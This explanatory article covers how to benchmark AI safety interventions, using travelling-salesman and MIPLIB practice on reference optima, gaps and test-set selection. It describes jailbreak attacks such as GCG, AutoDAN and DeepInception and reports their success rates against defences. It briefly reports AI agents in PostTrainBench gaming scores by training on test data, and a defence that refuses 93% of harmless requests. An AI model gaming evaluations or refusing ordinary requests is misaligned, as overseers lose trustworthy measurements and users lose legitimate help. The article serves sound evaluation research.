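# Benchmarking AI safety interventions: shared test sets, metrics and reference optima

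## How benchmarks with known best results work

A safety intervention is a change to an AI system intended to reduce a specified failure, such as deceiving users or complying with harmful requests. It may be a training procedure, a filter on the system's inputs or outputs, or an edit to the model itself. Several interventions often target the same failure, so choosing among them requires a fair comparison. The usual tool is a benchmark, which is a shared set of test problems with agreed scoring rules that lets different research groups compare results.

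Many AI benchmarks rank models by their scores on the same questions. These rankings help people choose a model, but they help much less with choosing a safety method, because models also differ in size, training data and much else. Suppose model A, which has a filter, complies with 4% of harmful requests, and model B, which has had extra safety training, complies with 9%. Model A ranks first. But if A complied with 5% without the filter, and B with 40% without the extra training, then the filter reduced compliance by one percentage point and the training reduced it by 31. Even these reductions do not show which method is better, since the filter might have worked as well as the training if it had been applied to B.

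To compare interventions, researchers apply each one to a separate copy of the same model and measure the results against the baseline, which is the untreated model's score. This ranks the interventions but does not show how much room for improvement remains. If the best of five interventions cuts the failure rate from 40% to 9%, then 9% may be close to the best anyone could achieve on that model, or a better method might reach 1%.

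Researchers in mathematical optimisation, the study of how to find the best solution among very many, have faced the same difficulty for decades. They deal with it by recording the best possible result for each shared test problem, or proved limits on it.

### The parts of a benchmark

A benchmark of this kind has four parts. The instances are the test problems, each completely specified. The rules set how much time, how many attempts and which information a method may use. The metric turns an outcome into a number, called the score. The reference is the number people compare the score with, and it is called a reference optimum when it represents the best possible result.

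A recent example comes from causal Bayesian optimisation, a family of methods that decide which variables of a system to set, and to what values, when experiments are expensive and something is known about what causes what. Huang, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Bayesian Optimization*, argue that earlier papers in the field used different datasets, code and metrics, which made comparison across papers unreliable. Their benchmark has thirteen tasks, each with a fixed configuration that specifies the permitted range of every variable, the direction of improvement, the amount of starting data, any constraints and the reference optimum. Every method runs with 20 random seeds under the same limits on trials, and one script scores all of them. The reference optimum is used only for scoring, and methods cannot access it during a run.

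### The travelling salesman problem

The best-documented case is TSPLIB, a much older library of travelling salesman problems. Each problem gives a list of cities and the distance between each pair, and the task is to find the shortest round trip that visits every city once. Reinelt (1991) published the library, which draws on various sources and gives known lower and upper bounds for every problem. According to the University of Waterloo, some of its 110 standard instances arose from drilling holes in circuit boards, where the holes take the place of cities. Others use real cities or are artificial.

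TSPLIB's documentation states exactly how to compute distances, including how to round them to whole numbers. According to Heidelberg University's *Questions and Answers*, no one has ever beaten a listed optimum, and everyone who believed they had done so had computed distances differently. Leaving out the rounding can give a shorter tour, but unrounded distances "would define different problem instances".

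Any tour that somebody finds gives an upper bound, because the shortest possible tour cannot be longer than that. The best-known result is the shortest tour on record. For the largest instance in the library, a circuit layout with 85,900 points, the University of Waterloo lists fifteen successive records. David Johnson set the first in June 1991 with a tour of 142,514,146 units. Keld Helsgaun set the last in May 2004 with a tour of 142,382,641 units, but nobody knew then whether anyone would find a shorter one.

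### How to prove that no better solution exists

A lower bound is harder to find because it must hold for every possible tour, and there are too many to check one at a time. The University of Waterloo's *Shortest-possible walking tour to 81,998 bars in South Korea* puts the number of possible tours at roughly 2 followed by 367,308 zeros. The research team nevertheless proved in 2025 that its tour was the shortest, to the second, based on its table of walking times.

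A small example shows how such a proof can work. Four cities lie at the corners of a square with 10 km sides, and each city gets the number 5. For any two cities, the numbers add up to 10, which is no more than the distance between them (10 km along a side, about 14 km along a diagonal). A tour has two legs at every city, so its length is at least twice the sum of the four numbers, or 40 km. The trip around the edge is exactly 40 km, so no tour can be shorter, and a reader can confirm this without trying any other route.

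On a real map, the best numbers of this sort usually give a bound somewhat below the length of the shortest tour. Finding them is a linear programme, a type of problem that computers solve quickly even when it is very large. To raise the bound, mathematicians add constraints that every tour must satisfy. For example, a tour must enter and leave any group of cities, so at least two of its legs must cross the group's border. In 1954 George Dantzig and two colleagues used this approach to prove a 49-city tour optimal, with an argument short enough to check by hand.

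Concorde, a computer program for the same task, adds thousands of such facts. When adding more stops helping, it splits the problem into two cases. Every tour crosses the border of a group of cities an even number of times, so it crosses either exactly twice or at least four times. Concorde computes a separate bound for each case and splits again if necessary. By the University of Waterloo's count, the largest instance solved grew from 120 cities in 1977 to 85,900 in 2006. With that last instance, Concorde had solved all 110 instances in TSPLIB.

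The proof for the 85,900-point layout took over 136 years of processor time, spread over many machines. Few people could repeat that, so Applegate, Bixby and colleagues (2009), in *Certification of an optimal TSP tour through 85,900 cities*, published a certificate, a data file that lets others confirm the result without redoing the search. It contains the tour, the tree of splits, and the numbers that establish a lower bound for each final branch. Before any splitting, the bound was about 142,381,678, which is 963 units below the length of Helsgaun's tour. After splitting, every branch had a bound above 142,382,640. Lengths are whole numbers, so no tour can be shorter than Helsgaun's, at 142,382,641. The checking program is 6,646 lines long and ran in about 569 hours. It does not rely on the linear-programming software, whose rounding errors can produce false bounds.

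Helsgaun's tour had thus been optimal since 2004. What changed with the proof was its status, from best-known result to reference optimum.

### The optimality gap

The optimality gap is the distance between a result and the reference, usually as a percentage of the reference. For a tour it is

gap = (length of the tour − reference) ÷ reference.

The answer depends a good deal on which reference the formula uses. Suppose a map's shortest possible tour is 1,020 km, the proven lower bound is 1,000 km, and the shortest tour found so far is 1,030 km. Two new methods produce tours of 1,050 and 1,040 km.

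| Reference | Length | Gap of the 1,050 km tour | Gap of the 1,040 km tour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proved lower bound | 1,000 km | 5.0% | 4.0% |
| True optimum | 1,020 km | 2.9% | 2.0% |
| Best-known tour | 1,030 km | 1.9% | 1.0% |

On an unsolved problem nobody can fill in the middle row, but the other two rows give a range for it. The optimum is at least the lower bound and at most the length of the best-known tour. The gap to the bound therefore never understates how far a tour is from optimal, and the gap to the best-known tour never overstates it. A researcher who has both can correctly report that the 1,050 km tour is between 1.9% and 5% too long.

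A researcher who has only the best-known tour can make no such statement. If the best-known tour were a poor 1,045 km, the 1,050 km tour would appear to be within half a percent of optimal, and every other method tested on that map would also look closer to optimal than it is. The 85,900-point layout had a small error of this kind. In 1991 Johnson's tour was the best known, so its measured gap was zero, but it was 0.09% longer than the optimum, which took another thirteen years to find.

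The two rows can also change independently. The University of Waterloo's *World TSP* tracks an instance with 1,904,711 places. Yuichi Nagata found the current best tour in October 2025, shortening the previous record by 44 metres on a trip of about 7.5 million kilometres. The lower bound dates from June 2007. The gap between the tour and the bound is about 3,500 km, or 0.0471%, and nobody can yet tell how much of it exists because the tour is too long and how much because the bound is too low. For most practical purposes this hardly matters, because a proved gap this small is a strong result even though the optimum is unknown.

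### Exact references and best-known ones

Most benchmarks outside the travelling salesman problem use a mixture of exact and estimated references. In Huang and colleagues' benchmark, four of the thirteen tasks use standard mathematical functions whose optimum follows from the formula, so the reference is exact. For others, the reference is the best value found by a large offline search. The search covered 10,000 random settings for a model of a coral reef and a 200 by 200 grid for a model of protein signalling. Huang and colleagues note that if the search missed the true optimum, all methods will seem closer to it than they are.

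Their scores use an improvement ratio, which is a method's improvement over its starting value divided by the improvement needed to reach the reference. In the tour example, a method that shortens the tour from 1,200 km to 1,050 km has gone 83% of the way to the true optimum, but 88% of the way to the best-known tour. They also cap the ratio at 1, so a method that beats the reference scores the same as one that equals it. The score therefore can't show when a method has beaten the reference, which is the clearest sign that the reference is weak.

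They argue that a weak reference still preserves the order of the methods on a given task, since it rescales all their scores equally. This is correct for a plain gap, as the table above illustrates, but it can fail when a score combines the gap with something else. One of their two metrics does this by adding a bonus for reaching the best value early. Suppose method A improves by 80 units on the last of 100 trials, and method B improves by 40 units on trial 70. With a reference 100 units from the start, A earns 0.8 and no bonus, while B earns 0.4 plus a bonus of 0.3, so A wins. If the true optimum is 200 units away, A earns 0.4 and B earns 0.2 plus the same 0.3, so B wins. The metric then divides both totals by the same constant, which doesn't affect the order.

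Ojaghi, Vilalta and Muñoz (2026) follow a stricter practice in *From Intents to Algorithms*, which studies rules for deciding which requests to admit to a data network of limited capacity and which path to send them along. They use an exact solver as the reference and call a result optimal only when the solver reports success with no remaining gap. If it stops without a certificate of optimality, they record its best solution and its bound separately and leave the case out of any claim about optimality gaps. All 150 of their main test cases had certificates. On those, the rule produced by their search matched the optimum in 50 cases and reached 95.8% of the proven optimum on average, so the remaining 4.2% is a real shortfall.

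The cases that a solver cannot finish tend to be the large and difficult ones, so an average that leaves out uncertified cases may be a poor guide to performance on them. A benchmark can instead keep every case and label each reference as proved or best-known. CVRPLib, a library for the related problem of planning delivery rounds for several vehicles, does this. In its widely used X set, 61 instances have proved optima. The other 39 have only best-known solutions, most of them probably optimal, and no one has improved on any since June 2021. Years of failed attempts by capable people are evidence that a record is hard to beat, but this evidence is weaker than a proof, and its strength depends on how many people tried.

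### What a competition leaves out

Even with good references, competitive testing shows which algorithm is faster but not why, an objection Hooker (1995) raised in *Testing Heuristics*. Each contestant includes every clever device its author can think of, so two entries differ in many respects at once, and the difference in performance cannot be traced to any one of them. Hooker also complained that authors tune their own code to the accepted test problems, and that no one can say how much tuning of a rival's code would be fair in return. He added that test problems tend to enter the literature in papers that report success on them, which favours problems that existing methods already handle. Once a set becomes standard, he argued, a new method with different strengths looks bad on it and may never be published.

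Hooker's alternative was the controlled experiment, which tests a stated explanation by changing one component and holding the rest fixed. His example used programs that determine whether a set of logical formulas can all be true together. Such a program picks a variable, tries both truth values and continues from there, and its speed seems to depend on the rule for picking. One explanation was that good rules lead to subproblems that are more likely to have a solution, and another was that they lead to simpler subproblems. Hooker and a co-author derived predictions from each explanation and tested them in deliberately plain programs that differed only in the picking rule. The results matched the predictions of the second explanation but not those of the first. The programs were slower than the published records, so the study would have counted as no contribution if judged by speed alone.

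Hooker would keep benchmarks for developing finished products but argued that research needs experiments. A study can contain both, as recent ones do. Ojaghi and colleagues compared their evolutionary search with a random search given the same budget. Evolution beat a simple greedy rule by 0.019 on a scale where 1 is optimal, but beat random search by only 0.006, so random search alone achieved roughly two thirds of the gain. Ojaghi and colleagues also removed single features from their rule and found that one mattered and another made no difference. When Huang and colleagues gave methods a faulty causal model of the system, the rankings changed substantially, so the success of some methods depends on that model's accuracy. Likewise, when an intervention combines a filter with new training data, the two should be tested separately as well as together.

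The complaint about narrow test sets is harder to answer with controls, because the results of a controlled experiment on an unrepresentative problem may not hold for other problems. TSPLIB's history is somewhat reassuring. Concorde and Helsgaun's program were developed through years of work on its instances, and the two programs later solved the Korean bar tour, which is not in the library. But street maps may resemble the library's city maps more closely than a new safety failure resembles an old one.

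### Three properties behind the method

The travelling salesman problem suits this kind of record-keeping for reasons that have little to do with salesmen.

TSPLIB's instances stay fixed. Johnson set a record in 1991 on the same layout that Concorde solved fifteen years later, and a tour from either date has the same length today. The maintainers stopped adding problems in 2013, according to Heidelberg University's *TSPLIB* page.

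Computing the value of a solution also takes little computation. A tour is an ordered list of cities, so anyone with a laptop can add up the distances and check the reported total. A library can therefore accept records from anyone. CVRPLib's *Updates* (2026) invites any person or group to submit an improved solution and lists it once the check is complete. A claim that a solution is optimal also needs a citable account of the method, because adding up the distances cannot confirm optimality.

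Finally, mathematicians can prove a bound on how much better an unknown solution could be than the best one found so far. The proof may take a century of processor time, and for the largest maps it may never entirely close the gap between the bound and the best known solution, but it gives a valid bound at every stage. A record does not provide such a bound on its own, even if it has stood for years.

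None of these properties is guaranteed in AI safety. A developer may withdraw or alter the target model. Somebody has to judge whether each reply counts as a failure, and judges can disagree. An intervention's low failure rate under today's attacks is not a bound, because a better attack would raise it.

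## What one test instance for a safety method must contain

A travelling salesman instance only needs to list the cities and give the rule for computing distances. An instance for a safety intervention must name the target model and its exact version, define the failure, list the test cases, and limit how much data and computing power the intervention's developers may use. It also needs random seeds (the starting numbers that determine the chance events in a run) and a grader (the rule, person or model that decides whether a response counts as a failure). If any of these is left unspecified, two teams can follow the instructions and still report results that aren't comparable.

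In *AISafetyLab*, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025) attribute much of the difficulty of comparing safety methods to differences in test data and target models. They built a toolkit with 13 jailbreak attacks (ways to get a model to answer requests it should refuse) and 16 defences. Their first experiment tested every defence on the same model, Vicuna-7B-v1.5, against the same attacks on the same 50 harmful instructions, and one grading model judged all the replies. For a few of the defences, the table gives the attack success rate and how often the model refused harmless requests.

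| Defence | GCG attack | AutoDAN attack | Average of 13 attacks | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 92% | 61.2% | 5.2% |
| Perplexity filter | 2% | 90% | 35.1% | 5.2% |
| Safe Unlearning | 10% | 18% | 14.8% | 20.0% |
| Robust Aligned | 6% | 30% | 11.8% | 93.2% |
| Prompt Guard | 0% | 0% | 0.0% | 5.2% |

### What goes wrong when an item is left open

The two attack columns show that a team's choice of test cases can change which defense looks better. The perplexity filter rejects requests whose wording is very improbable as ordinary language. It stops almost all GCG attacks, which add a string of near-gibberish to a request, but misses AutoDAN's attacks, which evolve readable prompts. A team that tested with GCG would therefore find the filter better than Safe Unlearning, which trains the model to lose harmful knowledge, while a team that tested with AutoDAN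 would find it far worse. Prompt Guard, which screens incoming requests, stopped everything in this set, but that doesn't show how well it would stop prompts designed to get past it.

The test cases must also include harmless requests, because a test with only harmful prompts can't detect a model that refuses too much. Averaged across the attacks, Robust Aligned looks slightly better than Safe Unlearning, but it refuses 93% of ordinary requests that sound dangerous, such as a programmer's question about how to "kill" a running process.

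The definition of failure can change a score just as much. One team might count every reply that isn't a refusal, while another counts only replies that would help somebody do harm. The DeepInception attack, which hides a request inside a piece of fiction, succeeded 40% of the time against Safe Unlearning, according to the grader. Zhang and colleagues note that many of these replies just told a story or repeated the question, and contained nothing precise or dangerous. Under the second definition, the attack's success rate would be lower than 40%.

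Teams that agree on the definition may still use different graders. One grader in the toolkit marks a reply safe if it contains a stock refusal phrase, and another marks it unsafe if it opens with the words the attacker wanted. A reply that begins "Sure, here is how" and then breaks off with an apology is safe by the first rule and unsafe by the second.

AI graders can also refuse to judge harmful replies, because they have had safety training of their own. *HELM Safety*, a 2024 collection of five safety benchmarks by Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, tested several models as graders on the replies of one badly behaved model. GPT-4o gave a usable verdict on every reply, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so on only 72.8%, mostly because it refused to grade harmful text. Suppose 40 of 100 replies are harmful and the grader refuses to judge 25 of those. A team that drops the unjudged replies will report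 15 failures in 75, or 20%, when the true rate is 40%.

Zhang and colleagues chose Vicuna as the target model because its weak safety makes differences between defences easy to see. Equally good methods would show smaller effects on a safer model. A test instance must specify the model's version as well as its name, because different versions can share a name. Kaiyom and colleagues noted that their results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet applied to the version of 20 June 2024, not to the one that Anthropic released under the same name that October.

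Even the same version of a model can behave differently depending on which company runs it. Some providers store the model's numbers at lower precision to save money, or accept only shorter inputs. The newest official guidance, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), therefore recommends recording the provider as well as the version. Using an openly downloadable model avoids most of these differences, because each team can run an identical file on its own machines.

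The rules on data should cover both amount and origin. Zhang and colleagues limited the defences that retrain the model to about 1,000 training samples each. Without a limit, a team with a hundred times as much data might win because of its dataset, and readers would credit its method. Origin matters because a team can raise its score by training on the test cases. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026), a catalogue of 195 safety benchmarks, describes PostTrainBench, in which AI agents try to improve a model within a compute limit. Agents trained on the test data and downloaded models that somebody else had already tuned. A team can also train on test cases by accident if it collects training data from the web and the test cases are there too.

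A compute budget has to include the trials run before the final one. If 20 settings of an intervention all truly fail 10% of the time, and each is tested on 50 cases with independent results, there is a 91% chance that at least one will show a failure rate of 4% or less. A team with enough compute for 20 trials that reports only the best will therefore seem to have a much better method than a team with enough for one. The remedy is to tune on some cases and report results on others. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests, as a starting point, using 70–80% of the cases for tuning and 20–30% for the final test, plus a handful for early exploration. It describes tuning on the reported cases as one of the most common and consequential mistakes in this kind of work. The budget should also limit the compute an intervention needs in use, because a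 defence that generates ten replies and keeps the safest has an obvious advantage over one that generates a single reply.

A test instance should require several random seeds, as Huang and colleagues' benchmark does with its 20, and a report of how much the results vary between them. Training the same model twice on the same data in a different order gives two slightly different models, and a model can also answer the same prompt differently from one run to the next. With 50 test cases, each reply counts for two percentage points, so a gap like the one between Robust Aligned and Safe Unlearning on a single attack may be luck. Fixed seeds help a second team repeat a run, but a different seed might have favoured another method. On commercial services, even a fixed seed does not guarantee the same output, because replies vary with how the provider groups requests on its computers.

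### Choosing the test cases

A complete instance can still be poor if its cases are nearly all alike. Optimisation researchers have a well-developed way of dealing with this. MIPLIB is a library of problems in which some quantities must be whole numbers, such as how many lorries to send. For its 2017 edition, a committee of 21 researchers, including developers of nine competing solvers (programs that find the best solution), started with 5,721 candidates. These were very unevenly spread across types of problem, and one family consisted of 360 variants of a single production-planning problem.

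The committee described each candidate by 105 features, such as its size, the share of quantities that must be whole numbers and the types of constraint. It also ran eight solvers on every candidate, which took almost 40 years of processor time. After removing unsuitable candidates, it reduced each large family to the five or ten members that differed most from one another, leaving 2,182 candidates. It then grouped these by similarity, separately for each of 11 sets of features, and looked for the largest selection in which no group had much more or less than its share. This search is a problem of the kind MIPLIB collects, so the committee used a solver to find the answer, a collection of 1,065 instances.

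For the smaller set used to compare solvers, the committee wanted problems that at least one solver could finish within four hours and that took at least half of the solvers ten seconds or more. Of the 1,065 instances, 499 met these and some further conditions. The final benchmark set has 240 instances, with no more than two from any family. The committee also balanced the set by the solvers' running times so that it would not favour any one solver. This partly addresses Hooker's complaint that test problems tend to suit the methods of whoever published them.

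Designers of a safety benchmark make this choice twice, once for the test cases within an instance and once for the instances in the whole set. Useful features of a test case would include the kind of harm, its severity, the language, the number of turns in the conversation, the attacker's disguise and whether the model can use tools. The equivalent of a MIPLIB family is a template, so fifty rewordings of one question about explosives should count as a single family. Difficulty can also be a feature. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published a statistical method for estimating the difficulty of each question and tried it on 22 language models and three benchmarks.

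MIPLIB's rules on difficulty need some changes to suit a safety benchmark. Its benchmark set excludes problems that no solver can finish, though many of them remain in the larger collection. Excluding every case that no current intervention can fix would hide the safety failures that most need attention. A harmful prompt that the untreated model always refuses can't be used to measure improvement, so it makes sense to select prompts on which the model fails.

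Selecting the prompts on which the untreated model failed can make a useless intervention look effective. Suppose the untreated model fails at random on each of 1,000 prompts one time in ten. A team runs it once, keeps the roughly 100 prompts on which it failed, and applies an intervention that has no effect. On the next run the model fails on about 10 of them, so the intervention appears to have removed 90% of the failures. To avoid this, the team has to run the untreated model again on the selected prompts and use the second score as the baseline.

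Balancing a test set also cannot supply cases that nobody has thought of. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 170 (81%) test only known risks with predefined triggers, such as a fixed list of jailbreak prompts. Another 33 search for new examples of risks that researchers already expect. Five cover problems that are well documented elsewhere in machine learning but rarely treated as safety problems, and only two look for behaviour that nobody had anticipated. A test set that combined all 210, perfectly balanced by topic, would still reveal little about unexpected failures.

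Only 72 of the 210 benchmarks (34%) include a statement of what they leave out. Yu and colleagues give the example of a jailbreak benchmark that openly excludes manipulation spread over several turns of conversation. A developer who reads that knows which further tests to run before releasing a model. Such statements matter even more for interventions, because a method may work by recognising the form of the listed attacks, and its score will then be least reliable for the attacks left out.

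### When raters disagree about harm

Solvers gave contradictory answers on 328 of MIPLIB's candidate instances, which can happen when they allow different rounding errors, and the committee kept these out of the benchmark set. Many safety researchers similarly ask several people to label each case and discard those on which too few agree. This makes the labels more consistent, but it also removes the borderline requests on which interventions may differ most.

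Whether to discard them depends on what the disagreement means. In *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks between November 2025 and January 2026. Some saw disagreement as an error to remove. One developer had built a benchmark on mental health, where even clinical psychiatrists struggled to agree on what counts as harm. He held group discussions and several rounds of labelling until the experts' answers were close enough. Another pointed out that a test must give consistent results before it can measure anything, but that consistency alone does not make it a good measure.

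Others thought disagreement between raters reflects real differences in what is harmful. One developer said the stereotypes that matter in a Western country may differ from those that matter elsewhere, so a good benchmark should cover the whole range of views and not force raters to agree. Yu and colleagues worry that the choice of raters can quietly favour some groups' perspectives over others'. If it does, high agreement may only mean the raters were alike.

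The interviews show that experienced developers hold both views, and each is probably right about some cases. They cannot show how common either view is, because they covered only five people, recruited mainly through the researchers' own contacts and social media. Having raters label the same replies again a week later can help to separate the cases. If a rater's labels change, the disagreement is at least partly noise, and clearer instructions may reduce it. If each rater is consistent but people from different countries or professions give different answers, more training would mostly teach them to hide a real difference.

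*BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), a set of biology tasks for AI agents, applies the second view to a whole benchmark. Refusal rates varied widely between providers, and the benchmark's developers concluded that no single pattern of refusals is correct because the acceptable level of risk depends on human values. They tag each task with its biosafety level, type of biological agent and category of risk, so that a hospital laboratory and the operator of a public chatbot could each set their own standard.

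Interventions can still be compared when raters genuinely disagree, as long as the benchmark keeps every rater's label. For example, one group of raters might count 10 harmful replies with intervention A and 20 with B, while a stricter group counts 25 and 35. The groups disagree about how much harm there is but agree that A is better. If the stricter group had counted 35 for A and 25 for B, there would be no single ranking to report, and averaging the two groups' counts would hide their disagreement about which intervention is better.

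### How test cases age

A safety test case can stop working over time, whereas the length of a tour never changes. The most immediate cause is leakage. Once test cases are public, they spread across the web, and developers use text from the web to train models. One developer interviewed by Li and colleagues considers a prompt valid only until he shares it with anyone, and he estimates an expiry date for every dataset he publishes.

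If an instance fixes a target model whose training ended before the test cases appeared, the target cannot have learned them. But the intervention may rely on a model that has, because a filter is often a separate, newer model and teams commonly use newer models to write training data. An instance should therefore set a cut-off date for the target and for every model the intervention relies on.

The second problem is saturation, which happens when scores get so close to the maximum that they no longer separate one method from another. In the 2024 results of Kaiyom and colleagues, the best model already scored 0.981 out of 1 on HarmBench, a widely used set of harmful requests. Adding cases can sometimes postpone saturation. An intervention with no failures in 50 cases could still have a true failure rate of up to about 6%, so two methods with perfect scores may differ considerably, and a set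 of 5,000 similar cases might show the difference. When the cases are too easy, a benchmark needs harder ones, which is why MIPLIB's committee replaced its 2010 set. The best of three commercial solvers typically took 36 seconds per problem when that set came out, and under 14 seconds on the same hardware by late 2018.

What counts as harm also changes. The words and targets of hate speech shift, so a list of slurs from some years ago will miss current ones and may include words that a community has since reclaimed. New subjects appear too. One interviewee mentioned the recent wave of bad advice about weight-loss drugs such as Ozempic, which older tests of medical misinformation could hardly have covered. It is difficult to tell from scores alone that a test is out of date, because an intervention can keep doing well on cases that no longer matter.

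All this calls for regular maintenance, and most safety benchmarks seem to get little. Solanke classes the code repositories of 137 of the 195 catalogued benchmarks as stale, along with 96 of the datasets. This is only a rough sign of neglect, since a finished benchmark such as TSPLIB may need no changes. But a safety benchmark left untouched for years deserves more suspicion, because its validity can depend on public opinion and on what a model has read, unlike the distances between cities in TSPLIB.

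Only one of the five developers interviewed regularly updated his benchmark. The others had not changed theirs since publication and had no plans to. They cited the cost and the lack of reward, and one had dropped plans to improve his benchmark because he could not find out whether anybody used it. Participants who worked in industry evaluated their companies' systems with internal tests rather than published benchmarks, and they kept adjusting those tests in response to user logs, complaints and simulated attacks.

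### Public or secret test cases

Leakage would matter much less if test cases were kept private. Scale AI does this with DualChem, a benchmark it released in October 2026. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, DualChem has 600 questions about chemistry that could be used for good or harm, and Scale keeps them private so that developers cannot train on them. Experts compiled the questions, and doctoral-level reviewers checked them. Scale tested about 30 leading models, which were generally right about half the time, with the best at about 67%. Models usually answered even when they recognised that a question might have a harmful use.

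WMDP-Chem is a public counterpart, with 408 multiple-choice questions on chemical knowledge related to weapons. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) used a fixed copy of this set and reported scores from 58.6% to 78.2% for the models it compared, where guessing would give 25%. Other laboratories can check those scores and identify errors in the answer key, but they cannot easily determine how much of a high score comes from a model having seen the questions in training. The set also leaves out information too sensitive to publish, so it cannot directly test the knowledge that worries governments most.

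DualChem has the opposite problem. Its scores are harder to inflate, but outsiders have to take the word of Scale and its reviewers that the answers are right and the questions are representative. People who wrongly believed they had beaten a TSPLIB record could find their mistake because the distance rules were public. A team that gets a surprisingly poor result on a secret test has no such way to tell whether its method or the test is at fault.

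A hidden test set also becomes less secret with use, because developers learn a little about its cases from every score. A team that submits a hundred variants and keeps the best has in effect tuned on the hidden set, so the host needs to limit submissions. Testing interventions also makes hosting more work, because the host must apply each method to the target model, or at least confirm that nobody has substituted a safer model.

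A host can combine the two approaches by publishing some cases from every category for development and inspection, and keeping the rest secret for scoring. It can also publish a digital fingerprint of the secret file on the first day. When the host retires the set and releases the file, anyone can check the answers and use the fingerprint to confirm that the questions never changed. Questions about chemical weapons may never be safe to release in full, so independent experts would have to audit them instead.

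### Who could host, revise and retire a shared set

Academic researchers have little reason to keep running a secret test, updating it and deciding when it has expired. MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities that released version 0.5 of a safety benchmark in 2024, could host the test instead. Such a consortium resembles MIPLIB's committee, where developers of rival solvers agreed on the problems by which others would judge them. Each competitor has a reason to object to a biased choice of problems, though they may all benefit from an easy test.

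NIST already has some of the infrastructure for shared testing. In July 2026 it launched Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation, a programme that tests models volunteered by developers on data the models have never seen. According to NIST's *FAQs*, the programme will use common metrics and publish its results. NIST will also accept datasets from outside researchers and test leading models on them. The first tasks cover quantum devices, genomics and events in videos, but not yet safety. NIST's AI centre, recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), worked with Scale on DualChem and chose its subject, chemistry. Li and colleagues suggest that a body like NIST could also collect information about who uses which benchmark, which would give developers feedback they lack.

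China is building a state-led alternative. In July 2026, a research centre under its Ministry of Industry and Information Technology began recruiting companies and experts to help develop a national benchmark (Chen, 2026, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*). The plan covers 31 risks in five categories and combines automated stress tests with human oversight. The centre wants the benchmark to support industrial compliance, which would give companies equally strong reasons to use it and to train for the test.

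Official guidance does not yet include a procedure that any of these hosts could use to compare interventions. The July 2026 document, issued by a network of nine countries and the European Union, has advice on versions, data splits and graders that also applies well to comparing interventions. But it mainly covers tests of what models can do, and it leaves out attacks on safeguards and tests of how models tend to behave, the two areas where most safety interventions apply. The document builds on a NIST draft that was open for comment until 31 March 2026, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*.

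There is no agreed rule for when to retire a benchmark. Li and colleagues propose that universities and companies define the conditions together, and they name saturation, a change in what counts as harm, and a growing difference between the test cases and what real users ask. When a host replaces a test set, it should give the new one a new version number and rerun the leading older interventions on it, because a 5% failure rate on version 1 can't be compared with a 9% rate on version 2. To rerun them, the host must have kept a working copy of every intervention and of the target model. If the model runs only on its developer's servers, the developer would have to agree to keep that version available for as long as the benchmark is in use.

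## Test cases that change in response to the defence

Releasing a new version of a test set every year or two is enough when the cases go out of date slowly, but attackers adapt faster than that. Once a defence is in use, anyone who wants to get past it can study it, try different approaches and keep whatever works. A benchmark whose harmful prompts are older than the defence only measures how well the defence stops attacks designed against earlier systems.

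In an extreme case, a filter could store a benchmark's 500 prompts and block only those. The attack success rate on the benchmark would be zero, but an attacker could get past the filter by changing one word of a prompt. A team that trains a model on published attacks and then tests it on similar ones may also underestimate how often new attacks succeed, though by less.

### A search inside a search

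Suppose a target model with defence d behaves properly on a share S(d, a) of the test cases when the attacker uses attack a. An attack here means a complete plan, which can treat each case differently. If A is the set of all attacks that the rules permit, the robustness of the defence is its score under the worst of them:

R(d) = min S(d, a), over all attacks a in A.

The best defence is the one with the highest robustness, so the full problem is to find

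max R(d) = max [ min S(d, a) ], over all defences d and, inside the brackets, over all attacks a in A.

A fixed test set replaces the inner minimum with a few attacks chosen in advance, which can reverse a ranking.

| | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Attack 3 | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence P | 95% | 90% | 30% | 30% |
| Defence Q | 80% | 75% | 70% | 70% |

On a benchmark with only the first two attacks, P is 15 points better than Q. An attacker who is free to choose would use attack 3 against both, and Q would then be 40 points better.

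Several attacks together are usually stronger than the best of them alone. If one attack succeeds on cases 1 to 20 out of 100 and another on cases 15 to 40, the defence scores 80% against the first and 74% against the second. An attacker who can use both succeeds on 40 cases, so the score to record is 60%.

Finding the value of even a single defence requires a search, whereas the length of a given tour is a simple sum that never changes. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) states that exact robustness is NP-hard to compute for image classifiers, even when the network has a single layer. No known method therefore computes it quickly in every case.

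The recorded score of a defence is the lowest that any attack has produced so far. As long as the model, cases and grader stay the same, a new attack can lower that score but never raise it. Records for the travelling salesman problem also move in only one direction, but they move because a better search has produced a better tour, whereas a better attack shows that an existing defence was worse than people thought.

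### A lower and an upper limit

Image classifiers are the clearest example of how researchers handle test cases that change in response to the defence, because the permitted attacks are exactly defined. A classifier names what a picture shows, and an attacker may change each pixel's colour values by up to a small limit, commonly 8/255 of the full range, or about 3%. The classifier's robustness is the share of test pictures it labels correctly whatever permitted change the attacker makes.

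For some pictures, a computer can prove that no permitted change alters the label. One method, interval bound propagation, follows the range of possible values through the network layer by layer. If the lowest possible score for the right label is above the highest possible score for every other label, no permitted attack can succeed on that picture, including attacks nobody has thought of. The share of pictures with such a proof is called the network's certified robustness.

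Certified robustness is usually lower than true robustness. Suppose an attacker can set a quantity x anywhere between 0.3 and 0.6, the right label scores 3x, and its only rival scores 2x. The right label always scores higher. But the certification method compares the right label's lowest score, 0.9, with the rival's highest, 1.2, so it can't certify the picture, even though no single x produces both scores.

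A successful attack, on the other hand, proves that the classifier is not robust on that picture. Together, proofs and attacks put the unknown value between two limits:

certified robustness ≤ true robustness ≤ score under the strongest known attack.

This bracket takes the place of a reference optimum. It also checks the proofs, because an attack that pushed the score below the certified value would mean the certification contained a mistake. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) uses the bracket as such a check.

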